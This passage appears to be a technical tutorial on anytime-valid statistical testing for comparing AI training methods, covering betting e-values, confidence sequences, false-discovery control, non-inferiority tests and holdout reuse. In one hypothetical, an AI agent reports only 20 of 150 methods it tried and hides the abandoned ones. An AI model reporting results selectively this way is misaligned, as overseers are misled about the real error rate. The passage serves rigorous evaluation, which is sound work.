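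In the earlier example of a paired comparison, one candidate won 13 of the 20 disagreements on 200 prompts. Wealth would be 1.2¹³ × 0.8⁷, or about 2.2, which is weak evidence. The team finds this promising and runs another 200 prompts, on which the candidate wins 17 disagreements and loses 3. The totals are now 30 wins and 10 losses, and wealth is 1.2³⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 25.5. This is above 20, so the team can declare an improvement. The team decided to continue after seeing the first result, which would have invalidated an ordinary test but does not invalidate this one.

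This freedom has a price. An ordinary one-sided 5% test on exactly 40 disagreements needs only 26 wins, while the betting test needs 30.

### Why the threshold works

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and the team bets until its wealth reaches 20 or until it has used N prompts. Stopping has the same effect as staking nothing on the remaining prompts, so the team's expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 is P, the expected final wealth is at least 20P, because wealth is at least 20 in those cases and can't be negative in the others. So 20P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%. This bound holds for every N, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%.

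The proof uses only the facts that wealth is never negative and that its expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. A process with the second property is called a supermartingale, or a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. The wealth of 25.5 is an e-value. An e-process is a statistic updated as data arrive, and its expected value is still at most one under the null whenever the analyst stops. The team's wealth over time is an e-process. Some null hypotheses allow many different distributions of the data, and there may be no single game that is fair under all of them and winnable when they are all false. Ramdas and colleagues have the bettor play a separate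 game against each part of the null hypothesis and count only the lowest wealth. The result is an e-process, though it may not be a supermartingale.

Wald's test fits the same framework, since his likelihood ratio for a 60% win rate uses the same factors of 1.2 and 0.8. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when both hypotheses are this precise, betting according to the likelihood ratio makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average if the alternative is true.

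### Choosing the stake

A poorly chosen stake can't raise the false-positive rate, but it can make the test slow. If the new method truly wins 60% of disagreements, a 20% stake brings wealth to 20 after about 150 disagreements. If it wins only 55%, the same stake produces almost no growth, because the losses almost exactly cancel the gains. At that win rate, a 10% stake would bring wealth to 20 after about 600 disagreements. With a 100% stake, the first loss reduces wealth to zero, and no later result can restore it.

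The team rarely knows the true win rate in advance, so it can split its starting wealth between several stakes, which statisticians call the method of mixtures. Suppose half goes to a 10% stake and half to a 50% stake. After 30 wins and 10 losses, the first half has grown 6-fold and the second 187-fold, so total wealth is about 97 times its starting value. An even split between two stakes always leaves the team with at least half of what the better stake alone would have produced.

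The team can also adjust the stake as scores come in. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) recommends a stake that is larger when past scores have varied less and that shrinks slowly as samples accumulate. The paper also proves that every martingale of this kind for the mean of scores between 0 and 1 is the wealth from some series of such bets, so the designer of a test only has to choose how much to stake.

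### From tests to intervals

A team usually wants to know whether there is an improvement and how large it is. It can estimate the size by playing many games at once, one against each possible value m of the true difference. Let D be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. On each prompt, the game against m multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.2(D − m), which for m = 0 gives the factors 1.2, 0.8 and 1 from before. The team keeps every value of m for which wealth has stayed below 20.

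For the 400 prompts in the example, the game against m = 0.002 ends with a wealth of about 21.7, so the team rules that value out. The game against m = 0.01 ends with 11.5, so that value remains possible. The dividing line is at about 0.003, which means the team can only be confident of an improvement of at least 0.3 points, although the observed improvement is 5 points. An ordinary one-sided interval for a fixed 400 prompts would start at 2.4 points. If the team had chosen a 50% stake in advance, the lower limit would have been 1.1 points. To get an upper limit as well, the team can split its starting wealth in each game, using half for the original bets and half to bet in the opposite direction.

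The intervals that remain form a confidence sequence. For all t, an ordinary 95% interval computed after t samples contains the true value with probability at least 95%. A confidence sequence provides the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 95%, the interval contains the true value for all t. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for all t" as the key difference. Howard and colleagues prove that the stronger guarantee is equivalent to 95% coverage at any stopping time, and even at a moment the analyst picks in hindsight. The observed mean can still be biased. If the team tends to stop when a candidate is ahead, the candidate's mean score at that point will be too high on average, even though the interval has the right coverage.

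Confidence sequences are not always hard to compute. For scores between 0 and 1, one of the formulas that Howard and colleagues give leads to the radius

r(t) = √[(t/4 + ρ) ln((t/4 + ρ)/(α²ρ))] / t,

where the team sets ρ in advance so that the interval is tightest around a sample size of its choice. The table compares this radius, tuned for 200 samples, with two others for a single candidate that passes about half its prompts:

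| Samples | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.194 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The confidence sequence is 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the ordinary interval, so the team needs about 2.5 to 3.5 times as many samples to reach the same width. That is the worst case, in which the team needs the full precision. If the difference turns out to be large, the team can stop long before the sample size it would have planned for a small difference. The confidence sequence is about half as wide as the intervals used in successive elimination and has the same kind of guarantee, so the team gives up nothing by switching to it.

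This formula still assumes the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of betting. The bets behind that interval usually lose money on average even when the null hypothesis is true, which makes the interval wider than necessary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use exactly fair bets, and their intervals are narrower when the scores vary little.

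Another formula from Howard and colleagues estimates the variance from the data. After 2,000 samples, its radius is about 0.055 for a candidate that passes half its prompts and about 0.017 for one that passes 99%, while the radius in the table is 0.036 for both. A safety team whose models rarely fail should therefore use an interval that adapts to the variance, but it can't put the observed variance into a formula that assumes the variance is known. When Howard and colleagues tried this on simulated data with an event that occurs 1% of the time, the intervals were too narrow and the false-positive rate exceeded its limit.

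### Sampling from a finite benchmark

The intervals so far apply to the mean over an unlimited population of prompts. If the team only wants the mean over a fixed list of benchmark prompts, it can get narrower intervals, because each score also gives information about the prompts that remain.

Say a benchmark has 200 prompts and the team is betting against a mean of 0.70, which would be 140 passes. After 100 randomly chosen prompts the candidate has passed 80. If the mean really is 0.70, only 60 passes are left among the other 100 prompts, so the next prompt has a 60% chance of a pass. The team now bets against 0.60 instead of 0.70. If the candidate keeps passing 80% of its prompts, these bets win much faster. In general, after t − 1 samples from a benchmark of N prompts, the value to bet against is

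(Nm − sum of scores so far) / (N − t + 1).

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that wealth in this game has the same guarantee. To estimate the mean over the wider population as well, *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, divides the allowed error between two steps. It computes a confidence sequence for the mean of a benchmark with N prompts, then widens it by √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)) on each side, where α₂ is the second step's share of the error. With α₂ = 0.025, this adds 0.105 to each side for 200 prompts and 0.015 for 10,000. So with 200 prompts, this method can't estimate the population mean to within 0.10, however the team samples them.

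The team can pick some prompts with higher probability than others. *CELEUS* starts from predicted scores for all the prompts it has not yet tested. When it tests one, it corrects the prediction and divides the correction by the probability with which it chose that prompt. The correction for a prompt that was twice as likely to be chosen therefore counts half as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The interval remains valid even if the predictions are bad, but good predictions make the corrections smaller and the interval narrower. Every remaining prompt must have some chance of selection. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) shows that very small probabilities force the team to bet cautiously, because a rarely chosen prompt can produce a huge correction.

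### The fair-draw condition

All of these guarantees require the expected value of the next score, given everything that has happened so far, to equal the mean that the team wants to estimate. For a finite benchmark, this expected value is the mean score of the remaining prompts. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that wealth is a martingale under every permitted betting strategy if and only if this requirement is met, so the proof depends on it.

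Under this condition, the team can use past scores to set the stake, decide when to stop, and choose which candidate to sample next. Choosing candidates this way is allowed because a skipped candidate keeps its current wealth. The scores need not be independent or come from one distribution. An opponent who had seen the team's next bet could even choose the distribution of the next score, as long as the mean stayed the same.

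A team can still easily break the condition by accident. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, but the new one is better on the topic that comes first in the test file. If the team goes through the file in order, the new method may win 17 disagreements in a row, which is enough to raise wealth above 20. Shuffling the prompts beforehand solves this. Prompts built from the same template cause a similar problem when they come one after another, because the score on the first helps to predict the others. The team can draw templates at random and treat the average score on each template as a single sample.

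The condition also fails if the team drops some results after seeing them, or revises a candidate in response to its scores and then tests it on the same items. If an AI judge does the scoring, the interval covers the mean of the judge's scores, which may differ from the true rate of safe responses.

A confidence sequence can sometimes reveal such a failure. If the true mean is constant, the team can narrow its interval by keeping only the values that lie in every interval so far. Howard and colleagues note that if no values remain, the mean has probably drifted. In a model evaluation, a change in the grader or the model's settings could cause this.

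Red-teaming breaks the condition on purpose, because testers look for prompts that make a model fail. A tester who follows up on each failure with similar prompts can't use the results to estimate the model's average score. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore instead test the null hypothesis that the model meets a minimum pass rate on every group of prompts above a certain size. If this is true, the model has at least that chance of passing the next prompt whichever of these groups it is drawn from, so the tester can choose among them freely.

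Suppose the minimum pass rate is 90%, and the tester uses Wald's likelihood ratio with an alternative of 70%. Each failure multiplies wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Five failures and eight passes bring it to about 32, so 13 prompts can be enough to show that the model has a weak spot. They do not show how common the weak spot is, except that it is at least as large as the minimum group size.

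### Elimination with narrower intervals

The simplest way to improve successive elimination is to replace its radius with that of a confidence sequence. The rest of the proof stays the same, because it only requires every interval to contain its candidate's true mean at all times. With five candidates and a total error probability of 5%, each candidate's confidence sequence gets an error probability of 1%.

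In the earlier example with means of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, eliminating the runner-up took about 20,700 samples. With the formula for r(t) above, tuned for 2,000 samples, it takes about 5,200. The total for all five candidates drops from 47,200 to about 12,300, which is not far above the roughly 8,600 for Track-and-Stop.

Paired betting can reduce the number further. For each pair of candidates, the team bets against the hypothesis that the first is at least as good as the second. It drops the first if wealth in that game reaches (K − 1)/δ, which is 80 for five candidates and an allowed error of 5%. Each of the best candidate's K − 1 rivals has at most a δ/(K − 1) chance of ever eliminating it, so the probability of dropping the best candidate is at most δ. All the games use the same scores, so they require no extra samples.

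If the top two candidates disagree on 15% of prompts, with the better one winning on 10% and losing on 5%, a test using the ideal stake eliminates the runner-up after about 520 prompts. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 35% of prompts and the elimination takes about 1,200. A team that has to learn the stake during the test might need 50% more prompts. Pairing helps here because ties leave the team's winnings unchanged, whereas it did not help with Hoeffding's inequality.

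These savings make elimination practical for the search with 150 candidates, where the threshold is 149/0.05 = 2,980. If the best candidate has a mean of 0.75, successive elimination with its original radius needs about 480 prompts to drop a candidate with a mean of 0.45. Paired betting with well-chosen stakes needs about 90 if the two candidates' errors are independent, and about 50 if the weaker one rarely passes a prompt that the best one fails. A team could therefore discard the 100 weakest candidates within a 200-prompt test and still have a 95% guarantee that it has kept the best one. That guarantee does not cover claims that particular candidates beat the baseline, which need thresholds that limit errors across all the claims together.

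## Theory: limiting errors across many candidates

Elimination finds the best candidate, and its guarantee already covers all K candidates. A team usually also wants to know which candidates, if any, beat the baseline, and each comparison with the baseline is another chance of a false claim. If 150 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline and the team runs a 5% test on each, it can expect up to 7.5 false claims of improvement.

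### Two error rates

Statisticians call each declared improvement a discovery. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the hypotheses tested. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false, or the expected value of V/R, where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the total number of discoveries. The share counts as zero if there are no discoveries.

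Suppose a team declares 20 improvements and one of them is false. An FDR limit of 5% allows this false share on average, but the familywise error rate counts even one false improvement as a complete failure. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, point out that a limit on the familywise error rate is also a limit on the FDR. The two rates are equal when no candidate beats the baseline, because every discovery is then false.

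Controlling the FDR suits a shortlist for further research, where one false discovery among 20 does little harm. It is a poor guide if the team will deploy a single method from the list, because the limit applies to the list as a whole. If the team picks the entry with the most surprising result, the chance that it is false may be far above 5%.

### Bonferroni and the price of more candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error equally among the K comparisons. It rejects a null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most α/K or, in a betting test, if the candidate's wealth reaches K/α. By the union bound, the familywise error rate is then at most α, however the candidates' scores depend on each other.

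In the earlier betting example, 30 wins on 40 decisive prompts (those that only one of the two models passes) at a 20% stake brought wealth to 25.5, above the threshold of 20 for a candidate tested alone. If the candidate is one of 150, the threshold rises to 150/0.05 = 3,000, and the team can't declare an improvement yet. But wealth grows exponentially when a candidate is better. At a win rate of 75%, each decisive prompt multiplies wealth by a typical factor of 1.084, so it takes about 37 decisive prompts to reach 20 and about 99 to reach 3,000.

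| Candidates | Wealth needed | Decisive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 37 |
| 10 | 200 | 65 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 99 |
| 1,500 | 30,000 | 127 |
| 15,000 | 300,000 | 156 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 28 decisive prompts per candidate, so the number of extra prompts each candidate needs grows only logarithmically. The team still has to use some samples on every candidate. A small test may also have too few prompts. In the example, one prompt in ten was decisive, so getting 99 decisive prompts would take about 990 prompts in total. A test of 200 prompts would have about 20 decisive ones, and winning all 20 would bring wealth only to 38 at this stake.

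A refinement called e-Holm lowers the threshold slightly without increasing error. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* to limit the familywise error rate over all pairs of models on a leaderboard and over every repeated run of the benchmark. The threshold starts at 1/α, and each candidate whose wealth is below 1/α raises it by its shortfall. With α = 0.05, if 30 of the 150 candidates have passed 20 and the other 120 have an average wealth of 2, the threshold is 20 + 120 × 18 = 2,180. This saves about four decisive prompts per candidate compared with Bonferroni.

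### Benjamini–Hochberg and e-BH

The standard way to limit the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K, and declares the first k candidates to be improvements. Each real improvement is therefore easier to declare when there are more of them. With 150 candidates, a single discovery requires a p-value of at most 0.00033, as under Bonferroni, but ten discoveries require p-values of at most 0.0033 each.

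BH keeps the FDR below α if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. If they can depend on each other in any way, the FDR can be higher by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. That factor is 5.6 for 150 candidates, so a nominal 5% FDR could be as high as 28%. To guarantee an FDR below 5% under any dependence, the team would have to run BH at 0.9%.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, removed the need for this correction with a version called e-BH, which takes e-values, such as betting wealth, in place of p-values. It declares the k candidates with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα). Suppose the six highest wealths among 150 candidates are as follows, and all the others are below 20:

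| Rank | Wealth | Needed at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 750 |
| 5 | 700 | 600 |
| 6 | 90 | 500 |

The fifth candidate is the last one that meets the e-BH threshold for its rank, so e-BH selects the top five, including three that miss the thresholds for their own ranks. Bonferroni would select none.

To prove the bound, suppose e-BH makes R discoveries. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the share of discoveries that are false, so that share is at most the sum of αE/K over all candidates that are no better than the baseline. There are at most K such candidates, and the expected value of E for each is at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. The e-values don't need to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values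 even when its terms are dependent.

In a search among training methods, the test results are dependent because every candidate is compared with the same baseline. An unlucky baseline run makes all of them look better. This dependence is often harmless for BH. Adaptive sampling adds a kind that is harder to handle, because each candidate's number of samples depends on how the others have scored.

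The drawback of e-BH is that an e-value is usually weaker evidence than a p-value from the same data. If the team had fixed the number of decisive prompts at 40 in advance, 30 wins would have a one-sided p-value of 0.0011. BH would accept that result if there were at least four discoveries among the 150 candidates, or at least 19 with the correction for arbitrary dependence. The same 30 wins give a wealth of 25.5, which e-BH would accept only if there were at least 118 discoveries. Wang and Ramdas accept that p-values often detect more when their assumptions hold. A team with a fixed test and one round of scoring should probably use BH, while one that samples adaptively or stops early has good reason to prefer e-BH.

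Eliminating candidates does not reduce the number of comparisons to correct for. If a team drops 100 of its 150 candidates after a few dozen prompts, it cannot simply set K to 50 for the rest. Wang and Ramdas show that it must run e-BH on the survivors at the lower level of α × 50/150, which leaves every threshold unchanged. The 100 dropped candidates still count because any of them could have become a discovery by scoring well.

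The team can restart the count only by using new data. If it resets each survivor's wealth to 1 and uses fresh prompts, K is 50. If it picks a single winner and tests only that one on a confirmation sample, K is 1 and a wealth of 20 is enough. A team that needs only one good method can save prompts this way. In the example, confirming one winner takes about 370 fresh prompts, compared with about 990 to declare an improvement during the search. If the first winner fails and the team tries the runner-up, K is 2.

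### Finding every improvement with fewer samples

Jamieson and Jain designed a bandit algorithm to find as many candidates as possible above a known baseline. It samples the candidate with the highest upper confidence limit among those not yet declared above the baseline, and applies BH after each sample. It stops sampling a candidate once it has declared it above the baseline, unless the team also wants the stricter familywise guarantee.

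Suppose k of n candidates beat the baseline, each by at least Δ. Leaving aside constants and very slowly growing terms, Jamieson and Jain give these sample sizes:

| Goal | Adaptive sampling | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the FDR and find most improvements | n/Δ² | (n/Δ²) ln(n/k) |
| Limit the familywise error rate and find all improvements | ((n − k) ln k + k ln(n − k))/Δ² | (n/Δ²) ln n |

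When 10 of 150 candidates are real improvements, adaptive sampling reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 2.7 for the first goal and 2.0 for the second. This gain holds even if the improvements are all the same size. It is modest because, to find all the improvements, an algorithm has to sample the 140 useless candidates about as heavily as the weakest real improvement to tell them apart.

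An algorithm can only put an upper bound on the size of any improvement it has missed, and this bound falls as samples accumulate. It can't rule out missed improvements entirely, because a remaining candidate might be better than the baseline by a tiny amount.

Because adaptive sampling makes the p-values dependent, Jamieson and Jain run BH at a much stricter level than the FDR they guarantee, about 0.12% for an FDR of 5%. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) raises this level to about 0.9% with a sharper proof, then replaces BH with e-BH, which needs no correction for dependence. The framework separates choosing what to sample from measuring evidence, and it keeps the FDR below its limit under any sampling or stopping rule, even if several teams share the candidates and each chooses what to test. In simulations with independent scores, the e-value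 version performed as well as the p-value version or better. A team can therefore keep its existing allocation method, whether successive halving or an agent's intuition, as long as it keeps a valid betting wealth for each candidate.

### When candidates keep arriving

Bonferroni and BH require K in advance, but an AI agent may go on proposing methods indefinitely. If we replace K with the number of candidates so far, the total allowed error grows without limit. The t-th candidate then needs a wealth of 20t, which allows errors of 5%, 2.5%, 1.7% and so on, and these add up to 28% after 150 candidates.

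One solution is to give the t-th candidate a level α_t, chosen so that all the levels add up to α. A common choice is α_t = 6α/(π²t²). This keeps the familywise error rate at or below α however many candidates are tested, but the levels soon become tiny. The first candidate gets 3%, the tenth 0.03%, and the 150th about 0.00014%. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, object that the chance of detecting a real improvement therefore tends to zero. That is true if every candidate gets the same number of samples, but later candidates can be given more. With betting, the 150th candidate needs a wealth of about 740,000, which takes 167 decisive prompts at a win rate of 75%, compared with 99 if the team had known K in advance.

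Foster and Stine (2008) proposed *α‐investing*, a rule that can keep testing without such a steep decline. The team starts with an error budget. Each test uses part of it, and each discovery restores some. Restoring some is justified because each discovery raises the total, so the team can make more false discoveries without raising their share. Foster and Stine proved a limit on a related quantity, the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. It is often close to the FDR but can differ from it.

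LORD, a later rule of this type, sets its levels by how recently the team made discoveries. It uses a decreasing series of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to one. With a starting budget W₀ below α and earlier discoveries at times τ, the level for the t-th candidate is

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) Σ γ_(t−τ),

where the sum runs over those discoveries. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, works through an example with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005. The first hypothesis has a level of 0.00027 and a p-value of 0.00009, so it is a discovery. This raises the next level to 0.0025. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here.

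With the same settings, if the first 149 candidates all fail, the level for the 150th is about 0.00014%, almost exactly the same as under the spending rule. Right after a discovery, the level is at least 0.24%, and a candidate needs only about 74 decisive prompts. LORD therefore helps a search that keeps finding real improvements, but does little during a long run without discoveries.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were real effects. Testing each at the 5% significance level found 64% of the real effects, or about 128. It also produced about 90 false discoveries, 5% of the 1,800 hypotheses with no effect, so 41% of all discoveries were false. With LORD, a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, here to 5%, only 1.1% of discoveries were false, but the share of real effects found fell to 29%.

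Two other rules, SAFFRON and ADDIS, waste less of the budget. SAFFRON saves budget when a p-value is large, which often makes it more powerful than LORD if many of the tested effects are real, according to *Online error control for platform trials* (2022). ADDIS also discards the weakest results.

The standard proofs that these rules limit the FDR assume independent p-values, but comparing every candidate with the same baseline makes the p-values dependent. An older rule, LOND, also limits the FDR under positive dependence. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee for LORD and SAFFRON to positive dependence among hypotheses that are close together in the sequence. A shared baseline links all the candidates, however far apart they are in the sequence, so this result does not clearly cover this case.

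A team can also test a batch of candidates as one hypothesis. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (Yang, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) runs a series of best-arm searches, each with its own baseline, and uses LORD to set the allowed error for each search. The null hypothesis for each search is that no candidate in the batch beats the baseline by more than a chosen margin. The intervals within each batch account for the number of candidates, and LORD limits the marginal FDR across batches. In simulations, the spending rule made hardly any discoveries and uncorrected testing made too many false ones, while LORD avoided both problems. This design would suit a project that looks for the best remedy for each of a series of alignment failures.

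### Recording abandoned attempts

All these methods require counting every candidate tried, including those not reported. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods, abandons 130 after disappointing early scores, and reports the other 20. A reader who sees 20 candidates will require a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400 before accepting an improvement. Because the agent tried 150, this threshold limits the familywise error rate to 150/400, or 37.5%, instead of 5%. The abandoned methods count because the agent would have reported any that had done well by luck. Robertson and colleagues cite the view that multiple testing combined with incomplete reporting may be the largest single cause of published findings that do not replicate.

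The log should therefore include every candidate that could have become a discovery, which excludes training runs that crash before producing a score. Sargsyan's software doesn't let the agent decide what to record. It automatically updates the error budget whenever the agent obtains a test result, and it treats code that crashes as producing no result.

The team also has to fix the number of candidates, K, for e-BH before it starts. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) note this requirement in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* and propose an algorithm called DISCO that relaxes it. The team can set K high to leave room for more candidates without needing many extra prompts. Doubling K doubles every threshold, which in the betting example requires about nine more decisive prompts per candidate.

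Keeping a complete log of tests does not correct for an invalid test. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, a t-test treated overlapping splits of the same data as independent. Three of five hypotheses got p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's strict levels. A valid test on separate held-out data gave the same three p-values of at least 0.125. When Sargsyan applied the faulty test to models that did not differ, it found a significant difference 37% of the time.

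### Safer without being less capable

A model that refuses every request would do very well on a test of safe responses, so teams usually also require that a method not harm the model's capabilities. A common check rejects a method only if its capability score is significantly worse than the baseline's. But the lack of a significant drop doesn't show that the method is harmless, and a smaller capability test lets more harmful methods through.

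A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a method's loss is acceptably small. The team first sets the largest loss it would tolerate, such as 2 points. The null hypothesis is that the method loses at least that much, and the method passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. The table compares the two rules at the 5% level, assuming the two models disagree on 15% of questions. The harmful method has a true loss of 5 points, and the harmless one has no loss.

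| Questions | Harmful method passes gate | Harmful method passes non-inferiority test | Harmless method passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 200 | 42% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 2,300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The gate passes a harmless method 95% of the time however few questions the test has, which makes it attractive to a team with a small test. A non-inferiority test on 200 questions rejects most harmless methods, because that is too few to rule out a loss of 2 points. A team using the non-inferiority test must either add questions or openly accept a larger loss.

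Correcting for many candidates makes the gate worse at catching harmful methods. If the team divides its 5% error rate among 150 candidates when testing each for harm, the harmful method passes a 200-question gate 94% of the time. In a non-inferiority test, the same correction makes passing harder.

The betting method from the previous section needs only a small change to test non-inferiority. Gao and colleagues test whether one model beats another by more than a preset margin, and a non-inferiority test uses a negative margin. The team bets against a true difference of −0.02. With a 13% stake, a win multiplies wealth by 1.133, a loss by 0.873 and a tie by 1.0026. Ties now count slightly in favour of the method being tested, because a model that had lost 2 points would produce a few more losses and fewer ties. A harmless method typically reaches a wealth of 20 after about 2,300 questions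 and a wealth of 3,000 after about 6,000 questions.

The claim that a method is safer and loses less than 2 points of capability is false if either half is false. The team can keep a separate wealth for each half and use the smaller as the e-value for the whole claim. If one half is false, its wealth has an expected value of at most 1, so the smaller of the two does too. The team therefore needs no further correction for running two tests per candidate and can give the smaller wealths directly to e-BH. It can also skip most of the capability questions by running that test only on candidates whose safety wealth is already high, since the others could not become discoveries.

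## Theory: test items reused after candidates learn from earlier scores

The guarantees so far assume that nobody designed a candidate using scores from the prompts that will test it. An automated search breaks this assumption when it learns from earlier scores and then reuses the same prompts. Suppose an agent scores 50 training methods on the same 200 prompts, studies the results and designs candidate 51. If it keeps whatever seemed to work, it partly keeps what happened to suit those prompts. Candidate 51 will therefore tend to score higher on them than on fresh prompts.

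Choosing which existing candidate to sample next does not cause this problem. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, imagine a table with a column of scores for each candidate, complete before the search begins. An adaptive method such as successive elimination only decides which cells to uncover. With 150 fixed candidates, a union bound over the 150 columns holds whatever order the team uncovers the cells in. But when an agent designs candidate 51 after seeing 50 scores, the contents of column 51 depend on those scores. Each score on 200 prompts can take 201 values, so there are up to 201⁵⁰ possible versions of candidate 51, and a union bound would have to cover them all.

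Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call this adaptive dependence. They point out that standard corrections for multiple testing, such as Bonferroni, account for picking the best of several candidates and for testing over many rounds, but not for adaptive dependence.

### Combining lucky guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the error can become. In its example, contestants in a machine-learning contest cannot see the correct yes-or-no labels of n items. One contestant submits k lists of random guesses, learns the score of each, and then submits the majority vote on every item among the lists that scored above 50%.

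On new items the vote is right half the time, like any other guess. On the contest's items, each list in the vote agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average, and voting accumulates these small advantages. As long as k is well below n, the vote scores about 0.5 + 0.23√(k/n). The best single list exceeds 0.5 by an amount of order √(ln k/n), which grows far more slowly with k. For a test with 200 items, the expected scores are:

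| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1,500 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

For 150 fixed lists, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee with 95% probability that no score is off by more than 0.147. The vote is the only one of the 151 submissions that uses feedback, yet its score is off by 0.19 on average.

An agent that merges every ingredient that seemed to help into one training recipe does something similar, though a recipe can't usually fit individual prompts this closely. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a more ordinary analysis. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, and split them into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. The simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated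 with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like careful checking. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

### Ways to reuse a test

The simplest remedy is to test each candidate on fresh prompts. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the team freezes each candidate before collecting a new audit sample, and a union bound covers all the candidates. This approach requires many more prompts. To estimate the scores of 150 fixed candidates to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all of them together, a team needs 1,740 prompts if the candidates share them and 261,000 if each needs its own. Candidates designed at the same time can share prompts, so 15 rounds of ten candidates would need about 26,000.

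Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout instead. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely, and Thresholdout handles each question about a candidate as follows:

1. Compare the candidate's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, return the training average.
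3. Otherwise return the holdout average with noise added, and deduct one from a budget of B such corrections.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set as long as the training scores are accurate, and when they are not, the noise hides the influence of any single item. The proof relies on differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one item can affect an algorithm's output. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) first connected this limit to overfitting. In theory, the number of questions the holdout set can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them need a correction. But the constants in the proof are so large that it requires about 58 million items for 150 questions, ten corrections and an error of 0.05. In the simulation with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the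 overfitting with 10,000 items, but at settings that the proof does not cover.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard rule called the Ladder. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set step, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. With a step of 0.02, the best score can improve at most about 50 times, so a short list of the record-setting submissions and their scores describes all the feedback. The possible lists are few enough to apply a union bound over them. With k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard's error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if contestants adapt to everything they see.

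The Ladder gives contestants no credit for small improvements and no accurate score for anything except the leader. It does stop the voting trick, because each new record makes the next one less likely. Only about ln k of k random lists set a record, and a vote among those gains little. Blum and Hardt tested this with 4,000 hidden labels and a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The reported score stayed within the error expected from picking the best of k random lists, while an ordinary leaderboard's score became steadily more biased.

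The protection weakens if one contestant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs is proportional to the number of accounts. A team of agents that get separate feedback and share what they learn would pose the same problem.

Another way to limit feedback is to cap the number of submissions, which limits k directly. Rounding the scores is less reliable, because it stops the voting trick only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 items. The contest site Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much too fine.

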